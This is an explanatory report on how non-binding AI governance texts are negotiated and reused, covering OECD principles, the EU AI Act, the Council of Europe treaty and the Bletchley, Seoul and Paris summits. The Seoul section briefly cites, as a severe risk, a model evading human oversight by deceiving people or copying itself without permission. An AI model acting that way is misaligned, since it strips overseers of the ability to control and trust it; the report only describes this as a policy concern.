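# Consensus documents in international AI governance and how later negotiations build on them

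## What a consensus document is and how one gets written

A consensus document is a text that the participants in a meeting or process have agreed to issue together. It usually has no legal force and may be called a declaration, joint statement, principles, guidelines or code of conduct. Since 2019, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups have agreed on many such texts about artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that year, and governments at the first AI Safety Summit issued a declaration in 2023. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that by November 2025 there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives of all kinds worldwide, and that 118 countries were outside the existing international ones.

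Lawyers call written commitments of this kind soft law, meaning that they guide conduct but are not legally binding. Their drafters often hope a treaty or statute will follow. If one does, it takes some work to tell whether the earlier text influenced it.

A treaty, protocol or convention is binding, which means it creates legal duties for the states that join it. The verbs usually show whether a text is binding. SPREP's *Multilateral Environmental Agreement Negotiator's Handbook* (2013), a guide for Pacific island delegates, recommends "shall" for duties and "should" or "may" for non-binding text. But "shall" can mislead, because negotiators often pair it with words that soften it, such as "as appropriate" or "encourage". UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, except for decisions on payments to the UN's budgets, as Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann explain in *The GA Handbook*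 (2017), the Swiss mission's guide to the Assembly.

Consensus means adopting a text without a vote because no participant formally objects. In a vote, the majority prevails and the minority goes on record as opposed. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, where everyone present votes the same way, because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by keeping quiet. Since 1975, the UN General Assembly has adopted most of its resolutions without a vote, and the share was 72% in the latest session that WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) covers.

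A company pledge also differs from a consensus document, because each firm promises something about its own conduct and can usually change that promise alone, even if several firms make pledges at the same time. If the firms and other parties agree on a shared text and issue it together, that text is a consensus document.

### Three ways to issue a text

Suppose twelve governments meet to discuss whether AI developers should have to submit powerful models to outside testers before release. Nine want a firm rule, two would accept voluntary testing, and one objects to any mention of pre-release testing. What they can publish depends on how they issue it.

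- By consensus, any of the twelve can block, so the text reads: "We recognise the value of appropriate testing of AI systems, in line with national circumstances."
- By endorsement, each government chooses whether to sign a finished statement, and those who stay out cannot block it. Nine sign this: "We will require outside testing of powerful AI models before release."
- In a chair's summary, the chair gives an account of the meeting that participants do not have to approve: "Most participants favoured a duty to test before release. Two preferred voluntary testing and one opposed any rule on timing."

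Everyone supports the first sentence, but it requires no one to do anything. The second has real content but lacks the support of three governments, possibly the ones whose developers matter most. The third commits no one, not even the nine, but a negotiator who came to the subject two years later would probably learn the most from it because it shows where the disagreement lies.

The presiding officer judges whether consensus exists, based on a "subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting", according to InforMEA's *Consensus*, an entry in the UN's glossary for environmental negotiators. A critical speech is not enough to stop adoption. A delegation must formally object, which InforMEA defines as informing the meeting, orally or in writing, that it objects to the proposal's adoption.

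Delegations disputed the meaning of "consensus" in March 2013, at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty whose rules required it. Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. According to Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*, some delegations replied that acceptance by the overwhelming majority was enough. That argument failed, and the conference ended without a treaty. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A state's power to block a text therefore depends on whether its supporters can take it to another forum that can vote. SPREP makes the same point about rules within a single body, where a delegation that pushes a minority view too far risks losing a vote if the rules allow one as a last resort.

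Opponents cannot block a document that others adopt by endorsement, but they remain outside it. In June 2025 the Nice Declaration, a call for an ambitious treaty on plastic pollution, gathered nearly 100 signatories. In August they took part in a UN negotiating round on that treaty, but the round failed, according to Agence Europe's *Resumption of negotiations for a ‘plastic pollution treaty’ ended in another failure* (2025). Their number did not help them because the round required consensus.

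*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* is a clear example of a text that chairs issue alone. It followed seven months of meetings by a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, held before the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired. The group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, published the statement under their own names. They list points that the group accepted and describe its exchanges on compatible standards as "inconclusive". They also assert that AI needs a designed system of governance, while admitting that the group had not properly debated the question. Quoting the statement as the view of the 29 states is therefore a misreading. The co-chairs of the UN's AI dialogue also issued a summary, in 2026.

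### From mandate to adoption

Gleckman warns in *Procedure and Format* that no two UN negotiations of a treaty or major policy declaration follow the same rules. Any account of the usual steps is therefore a composite. The plastics treaty talks illustrate many of these steps. The talks aim at a binding instrument, but delegates draft a declaration in much the same way.

Writing a consensus document begins with a mandate, an agreed instruction that sets out what a negotiating body may produce and by when. A mandate can rule out negotiation. General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, provides for an annual two-day exchange among governments, companies, scientists and civil society, and Camelli and de Mooij describe the format as non-negotiating. When a mandate calls for a text, delegates keep arguing about what the mandate covers. The plastics talks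 are based on a UN Environment Assembly resolution, and four years in, both camps still cite it. An industry association says the mandate is to end plastic pollution, not to rewrite the rules on chemicals, while the Ocean Conservancy, a campaign group, says that leaving production limits out of the treaty ignores the mandate. Both positions appear in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*.

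Governments, and sometimes others, then send in written submissions, and somebody turns them into a first full draft, which diplomats call the zero draft. Who writes it varies. In the General Assembly, it is usually the member state that sponsors the resolution. For the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, the negotiating committee asked its secretariat for a basic text. For the Biosafety Protocol, on trade in living modified organisms, the secretariat drafted the less controversial provisions, and the chair drafted the hard ones from countries' submissions. A United Nations review of treaty-making found that treaty conferences generally worked from a draft by some other body. SPREP advises delegations to consider early which route suits them, including whether a secretariat draft would reflect their views.

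Delegates next go through the draft paragraph by paragraph, in rounds called readings. After each round, the chair or sponsor circulates a new version. If the chair keeps the draft and revises it after every round, diplomats call it a rolling text, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Square brackets mark words that delegates have not yet agreed on. A delegation may oppose the bracketed words outright, or only want time to consult.

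Ruder and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented resolution about chocolate. The European Union and the G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, want to delete "Swiss" before "chocolate". South Korea wants to add "and mental" to a clause on physical well-being. The United States, Japan and others will respond on another paragraph after consulting their health ministries. One paragraph is marked "agreed", and another "agreed ad ref", which means delegates accept it in principle but are waiting for final confirmation from their capitals.

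Real drafts can contain many brackets, sometimes several in one sentence. In a Biosafety Protocol draft of February 1999, the sentence on notifying shipments had brackets around "import" and "export", and around "may" and "shall", so it was unsettled who would have to give notice and whether notice would be required at all. During the talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity, one revised text still had 350 brackets at the committee's sixth session.

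Brackets are hard to remove in plenary sessions, so chairs send the difficult passages to smaller groups. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 August 2025* (2025) records that the plastics talks had contact groups on particular articles that day, with informal and "informal-informal" groups beneath them. A chair can also ask a trusted delegate to find a compromise on a set of issues. Diplomats have called such a person a "friend of the chair" for decades, according to *Multilateral Conferences and Diplomacy*, a glossary from UNITAR, the UN's training institute.

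When delegates can't agree on new wording, they fall back on agreed language, which is wording that states have already accepted in an earlier text. Ruder and colleagues rank a phrase from a resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus above one from a resolution that went to a vote, and they give phrases from the Assembly's smaller subsidiary bodies a lower standing. By the same logic, wording from a summit of thirty governments presumably counts for less at the UN than wording from the whole Assembly.

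Drafters who cannot agree can also choose vague wording. SPREP advises treaty negotiators to avoid "constructive ambiguity" because a compliance committee may later have to interpret the phrase and may reach an unforeseen result. A non-binding declaration seldom has a compliance committee, so ambiguity poses less risk to its drafters and is likely to be more common.

Once negotiators reach a tentative deal, many need their governments' approval. The chair puts the draft under a silence procedure, which treats the text as agreed if no government objects by a deadline. Normally a formal meeting follows. In 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall, the General Assembly also used the procedure to adopt formal decisions, and its president, Muhammad-Bande (2020), circulated guidance on what would happen if someone wanted a vote.

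Adoption takes seconds. The presiding officer asks whether there is consensus and, if no one objects, announces, "It is so decided." If the wording is still in dispute and the rules allow it, a delegation can ask for a vote instead. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* describes this fallback for committees.

Governments that let a text pass can still put their disagreement on record. When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. A non-binding text has no legal effect to exclude, so governments instead give an explanation of position, a statement before or after adoption of how they read a paragraph or why they do not feel committed to it. A delegation may also ask for its view to go into the meeting report. SPREP cautions that it has to ask expressly, since reports tend to refer to "some representatives"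 without naming them. These statements are easy to overlook years later, and a reader who has only the adopted text will think governments agreed more than they did.

### Where companies and civil society come in

Organisers call a process multistakeholder when it is open to companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society as well as governments. How open it is varies greatly from one step to the next. Written submissions are the easiest way to take part, and Camelli and de Mooij recommend them for the UN's AI dialogue, along with regional consultations. Under environmental treaties, the secretariat may also circulate observers' statements on agenda items. In plenary, observers may speak after the governments if time remains. SPREP describes this as a privilege that the parties can withdraw.

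Observers are usually kept out of the meetings where the text is negotiated. They may sit in working groups and general contact groups, but drafting groups and informal groups usually exclude them, or admit them for an opening phase in which they speak only if the chair invites them. At the General Assembly, only member states or the Assembly's president can submit a draft resolution. Formal meetings there have been open to the public in recent years, but the negotiating happens in informal meetings, which can be closed. An outsider can therefore watch a resolution being adopted without having seen the negotiation over its wording. The plastics talks moved further toward closed negotiation in 2026, and Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that people who want a strong agreement have complained about exclusion.

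People outside government rarely get to help draft consensus documents. Some companies, engineers and civil society groups did at NETmundial, a 2014 meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. Many AI forums also include members from outside government, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying out the commitments. He studied these forums up to mid-2025, partly by attending them. Experts can write what they like in unofficial dialogues, also known as track two, where they speak for themselves and not for their governments, but no government has agreed to the texts they produce.

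### What a later negotiation can take over

Negotiators can take four things from an earlier consensus document: wording, an agenda or mandate, an agreed account of the facts, and an institution. These are specific enough to check, unlike a general claim of influence.

A later text borrows wording from an earlier one when it repeats a distinctive phrase and its drafters had the earlier text in front of them. Words such as "safe" or "transparent" are not evidence of borrowing, because almost every AI text contains them. Good evidence would be a citation, a drafting record, or an unusual definition copied nearly whole. The changes matter as much as the copying, including whether "should" became "shall", which qualifiers were added, and which commitments were dropped.

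An earlier text sets a later body's agenda if the body discusses a subject because the text put it there, and provides its mandate if the text contains the instruction to negotiate. Readers can check for either in the decision that launched the talks. For example, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the non-binding Bonn Guidelines on access to genetic resources in 2002. At a world summit that same year, governments agreed to develop an international regime on the subject, and the binding Nagoya Protocol followed in 2010. SPREP concludes that the guidelines influenced the protocol. That is plausible, but on this account the call for a new regime came from the summit. Establishing what the guidelines themselves contributed would require comparing the clauses of the two texts.

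An agreed account of the facts describes the problem in a way that later negotiators accept without reopening the argument. Natorski finds the same very general account in documents from the UN, the OECD and other bodies: AI is changing the world, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. That statement is too broad for anyone to show that a later treaty depended on it. The 2023 summit declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is specific enough for one to check whether later texts keep it, weaken it or leave it out. Someone also has to vouch for the facts. Singh and Verdier's working group compiled a review of existing AI governance initiatives from what the organisations declared about themselves, but the group's rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify it. They left it to group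 members and certain UN negotiators as raw material.

An institution is a body, office or regular meeting that goes on working after the text is finished. It is fairly easy to check whether an institution exists, and its founding decision normally cites its origins. Camelli and de Mooij trace one example at the UN. An advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI in 2024, member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact that year, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. An institution can matter even if the original wording disappears, because its staff may prepare the next draft.

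A bare mention is not evidence of any of the four. When the General Assembly "takes note of" a report, it acknowledges receiving it without approving or disapproving. In SPREP's scale of verbs, "welcomes" signals support and "endorses" signals strong support.

### Who decides what the basis is

Governments often go further and claim that a text they favour is the basis for negotiation, meaning the text that the parties accept as the starting draft for a further agreement. The claim matters because once delegates accept a draft as the basis, they propose amendments to its paragraphs. A government that wants something the draft lacks must get it added, and under consensus a single opponent can keep the new paragraph in brackets until time runs out.

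There is no agreed test for when a text has reached this status. A chair may propose that enough views have been collected to begin drafting, but the parties decide whether to accept the resulting draft, and they can later withdraw their acceptance. SPREP notes that too many brackets in a text may lead the parties to reconsider whether it is a useful basis.

The plastics treaty talks show how negotiators can disagree over which text to work from. A chair's text of December 2024 served as the basis for much of the group work in August 2025, according to IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance*. On 13 August, the day before the talks were due to end, the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, presented a new draft. Delegates raised more than a dozen points of order. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many called the draft unbalanced and said it could not be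 the basis for further negotiations; among other things, it had no article on health and no measures on the earlier stages of the plastics life cycle. The conservation union IUCN, in *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025), granted that a chair may offer new text but insisted that it stay within the mandate.

Vayas tried again with a revised text, but the round still ended without a treaty (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025*, 2025). Pacific Environment, a campaign group with a stake in the outcome, counted at least eighty countries that had refused the chair's texts as a basis for negotiation (*Resumed fifth global plastics treaty negotiations end with no agreement*). The group expected any further talks to return to the December 2024 draft.

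The next chair, Julio Cordano, chose a more modest title, "aid to negotiations", for the paper he wrote for the round due in Nairobi in March 2027. It offers optional wording for each side, including language that would take plastic production out of the treaty's scope. Critics attacked it at once, and one of them, Bjorn Beeler of the International Pollutants Elimination Network, pointed out that it is not the treaty text, KSL reported in December 2026. But if delegates in Nairobi start amending its paragraphs, it will be the basis for the talks in practice.

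## The OECD's AI principles and the laws that reused their wording

The OECD's AI principles have no legal force, but their definition of an AI system reappears almost word for word in two texts that governments wrote to be binding. These are the AI Act, which the European Union (EU) passed in 2024, and a treaty on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the same year. This is probably the firmest evidence among AI texts of later drafters taking wording from a consensus document. However, the OECD had itself rewritten the definition in 2023, partly to fit laws that were still in progress.

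### From expert group to ministers

In May 2018, the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to convene experts to work out what the principles should cover. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, technical bodies and universities joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates on the committee then wrote a draft based on the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting in mid-March. Ministers adopted it in the OECD Council on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This fits Natorski's finding that, in AI forums generally, outsiders contributed early and governments made the final decisions.

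Five of the principles are for everyone who builds or uses AI. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations for governments cover research funding, data and computing infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Almost every sentence uses "should", often with a qualifier such as "as appropriate". The OECD expects governments that adhere to a Recommendation to do their best to carry it out, but they have no legal duty to.

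Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD's AI principles, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU, by May 2024 and still gave that number in July 2026. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) count all 38 OECD members and eight non-members among the adherents.

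The principles reached a wider group a month after their adoption. At Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's text. On another page, the OECD says the leaders "endorsed" them, which is a stronger verb than "welcomed" on SPREP's scale for negotiators.

The 2019 text also required a review within five years, which led to a revision in May 2024. Governments added passages on misinformation, misuse outside a system's intended purpose and environmental sustainability. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then the OECD had built a staffed operation around the principles. It launched an online policy observatory and a network of experts in 2020, and in 2022 it created a working party on AI governance, which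 prepared the review. In July 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments, partnered with the OECD. These bodies make the wording much easier to keep current than that of a declaration agreed at a one-off meeting.

### One definition in three texts

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The table compares that definition with the 2023 revision, Article 3(1) of the AI Act and Article 2 of the Council of Europe treaty. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the AI Act definition, and the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes the main sentence of the treaty's.

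| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | same | same | same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| How it works | not described | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
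| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 | as OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | absent | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD 2023 |

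The 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" did not describe large language models well, because developers do not program all of such a model's objectives directly. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback. The OECD gave this as an example of implicit objectives when it explained the 2023 changes. It also added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too.

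The treaty's drafters copied the OECD's revised definition nearly whole. In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, they describe their definition as "drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD". Their change from "can" to "may" probably makes no practical difference.

The EU's lawmakers took the AI Act's wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments from the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, but for autonomy they used the 2019 phrase "varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had removed that phrase because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. Under the Act, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so software that never changes after its release can still be an AI system.

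The OECD and legislators influenced each other's definitions of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system, two years before the OECD added the word. In 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act's final text, OECD governments decided to update the definition urgently and leave the rest of the review for later. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD said the update was a chance to align its definition with rule-making elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the new definition was expected to go into the Act.

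The OECD had its own interest in alignment, which it wrote would reinforce the principles' "foundational position" in international AI governance. It now says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system and its lifecycle, but it is an interested party, and "use" covers both legislation and guidance. The EU and Council of Europe texts support this claim, as does the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress adopted the 2019 definition almost unchanged. However, when the OECD revises its text, a statute that copied the old version, as this one did, stays the same until legislators amend it.

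### Why negotiators wanted the same words

A law on AI needs to define which software it covers, and experts had found it hard to agree on a definition. Governments that reuse an existing one avoid repeating that argument. The EU gave further reasons in one of the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page lists these reasons as legal certainty, international convergence and "wide acceptance". The treaty's drafters wanted to harmonise terms so that states could apply several AI instruments coherently within their own legal systems. They also praised the quality of the OECD's work.

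If Norway, Japan and the EU define AI differently, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants in all three may have to argue three times that its tool does or doesn't count as AI, and might get three different answers. With one definition, it should have to argue the point only once. The company's duties can still differ completely from one law to another, because the definition determines only what a law applies to.

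Different texts can interpret the same wording differently. Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which means traditional software that follows fixed instructions. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's treaty uses the same phrase. The OECD's definition does not include it, and the OECD's explanation of its 2023 changes gives human-written rules as one source of a system's implicit objectives, which seems to leave more room for rule-based systems. The treaty's drafters probably took the phrase from the EU, since they list the AI Act among the texts they considered and the Commission represented the EU in the negotiations.

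Different authorities will also interpret the definition, so over time the EU's Court of Justice and a Japanese regulator could reach different conclusions about the same product. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the definition mechanically and call for an assessment of each system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. States that join the treaty may specify the definition further in their own law, as long as they don't narrow it.

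The treaty's drafters borrowed from the OECD in one other place, to explain what they meant by the "lifecycle" of an AI system. They listed eight activities, from planning and design to retirement, and credited the OECD's latest work as their inspiration. One sentence, on when an operator may retire a system, is nearly identical in the two documents. The drafters deliberately put the list in the explanatory report rather than the treaty, because the activities may change with the technology. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so the borrowed list carries much less weight than the borrowed definition.

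There is far less evidence that the OECD's principles themselves passed into the Council of Europe's treaty. The treaty's seven principles include privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability, but many other AI texts include these too. The OECD's recommendations on research investment and the labour market have no real counterpart in the treaty, because it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. The negotiators' mandate came from the Council's ministers, who told them to work from the Council's own standards on those three subjects.

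### How the treaty came about

In 2019, the Council of Europe asked a committee whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible. The committee set out possible elements of one in December 2021, and a successor committee started drafting in 2022. The 46 member states took part, as did the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia. By the Council of Europe's count, 68 people from civil society, universities and industry joined as observers, as did international organisations including the OECD and UNESCO.

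In December 2023 the committee released the text from its second reading, which the Council of Europe (2023) labelled as the basis for the third and final reading. All the text's provisions were still subject to scrutiny reservations, meaning that governments had kept the right to examine them further before agreeing. The Council's ministers adopted the finished treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

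The negotiators disagreed about the treaty's coverage of private companies and reached a compromise in Article 3. Every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. For all other companies, a party must address the risks but can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, or it may take "other appropriate measures", which can be administrative or even voluntary. Each party must declare which route it is taking. A government could therefore join the treaty, rely on voluntary measures for its AI companies and still comply, provided those measures address the risks. The drafters wrote that they expect governments on the second route to change their approach as their regulation of the private sector develops.

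The declarations made so far use both routes. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU intends to do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. All three declarations are on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page of the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl. The shared definition makes the treaty easier for the EU to carry out, because the AI Act already covers much the same systems.

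Other provisions also leave governments considerable room. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Many obligations require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may be able to comply with laws it already has. The drafters also stated that they did not intend to create new human rights.

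The treaty replaced "should" with binding obligations, but its reach is narrower. The OECD's principles call on "all AI actors", including companies, to put them into practice. The treaty places its duties on governments and lets each government decide how far those duties extend to the companies that build most AI.

### Signatures and ratifications

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl. They are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five countries from outside Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Six non-member states that joined the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed.

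Signing shows that a government supports a treaty and may intend to join, but the treaty usually binds it only after ratification, the formal act of agreeing to it. Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

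The Council of Europe's treaty is not in force and has no date for taking effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count toward the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so unless more countries sign, the three would have to come from the fifteen member states that have. A waiting period follows the last required ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

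The borrowed definition has legal force in the EU through the AI Act, which applies directly to companies, but the treaty that copied the OECD's wording more closely does not yet bind anyone.

### UNESCO's wider support

The AI Act and the treaty reused the OECD's wording even though UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has broader support, so breadth of support does not seem to decide which texts negotiators copy. Golpayegani and colleagues report that 193 countries signed up to the Recommendation, about four times as many as adhere to the OECD's principles. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in November 2021, early enough for the drafters of both the AI Act and the treaty to use it. Like the OECD's text, it is voluntary.

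Yet neither definition comes from UNESCO. The Council of Europe lists the UNESCO Recommendation alongside the OECD's among the instruments its negotiators took into account, but it credits only the OECD with the definition. UNESCO and the OECD both took part in the treaty negotiations, so access does not explain the difference.

A better explanation is that UNESCO had no comparable clause. Its drafters chose not to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD saw the same problem and revised its definition, and the new version came out when lawmakers in Brussels and Strasbourg needed one. Many of the treaty's negotiators also knew the wording already, because their governments had approved it at the OECD only months before finishing the treaty. Seven of the eleven states that joined the talks from outside the Council of Europe are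 OECD members, as are many of the Council's own members.

This comparison covers only wording. Ministries may well have used the UNESCO text to write national AI policies, which a search for copied clauses in two European instruments would not detect. The comparison does suggest that a negotiator who needs a legal definition will prefer a precise one from 47 governments to general principles from 193.

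### The Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, under a programme called the Hiroshima Process. Governments agreed the code, but companies are supposed to carry it out. The treaty's drafters took the code into account. They also named a G7 leaders' statement on the process and the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit as inspirations, but did not credit either as the source of a definition.

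The code's main result so far is a voluntary reporting framework, launched by the G7 and run by the OECD, in which AI developers describe how they manage risks. The OECD says the framework is meant to make developers' risk management easier to compare and to help identify good practice. Unlike a list of principles, the reports can show, for example, whether two companies mean the same thing by testing a model before release. But companies can choose not to report, and what they report may differ from what they do.

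An updated version of the framework followed in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the framework in the texts they issued in June. The OECD can keep collecting reports without a new summit statement. The omission could still matter, because companies have less reason to keep filing voluntary reports if the governments that asked for them stop mentioning them.

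## The declarations of the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. Each produced a non-binding declaration, and none of the declarations has led to a treaty. In the first, issued at Bletchley Park in England, governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The fourth, issued in New Delhi, has about three times as many supporters as the first and does not contain the word "risk". The summits also produced a scientific report, a network of government testing bodies and a set of company safety commitments. These have lasted better than the warning, and they came mainly from side papers that the hosts or smaller groups issued.

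### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK opened the first AI summit two days after the G7 issued the Hiroshima code. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They agreed to it on the opening day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The declaration ends with a list of the countries "represented" rather than signatories. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

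The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It says these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might misuse a model, or developers might fail to control one whose behaviour did not match human intentions.

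The participants were much vaguer about what to do. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that these policies might differ. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Their most specific undertaking was to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

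A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. China was not in this group. The participants recognised the importance of bringing together governments and the developers in their countries to work on safety testing. In another chair's statement, the UK announced an international report on the science of frontier AI; the declaration does not mention this report.

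### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit, which produced three government texts. Leaders representing ten countries and the EU, the same group as in the Bletchley statement on testing, issued the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

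The ministers' statement describes severe risk more precisely than any other summit text. It gives two examples of capabilities that could pose such a risk. A model could help a non-state group make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

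None of this created a duty, because the ministers only "recognize" their role in managing risks and "plan to" identify thresholds. A government that never proposed a threshold would not have broken a commitment.

The leaders' annex had a clearer result: a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the governments had agreed to launch the network, but the text they signed expressed only a "shared ambition to develop" one. The institutes held their first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

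### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit and gave more attention to access, jobs and energy. Their statement was nearly finished three days before the summit opened, when EU delegations received the full text with "XX" in place of the number of countries (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The opening of the final version, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, differs only in spelling out an abbreviation. A government that disliked the statement could therefore do little at the summit except refuse to sign.

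The participants announced a platform, launched by its founding members, to support AI projects in the public interest. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency planned to open that April, as Climate Action reported. One short paragraph out of six covered safety. In it, the participants commended the two earlier summits and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", or the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention severe risks or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

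ThePrint counted 58 signatory countries, plus the EU and the African Union. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

Britain and America seem to have had different objections. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but this cannot fully explain Britain's objection, because the footnote describes the limit as the approach of the previous summits, whose texts Britain had accepted.

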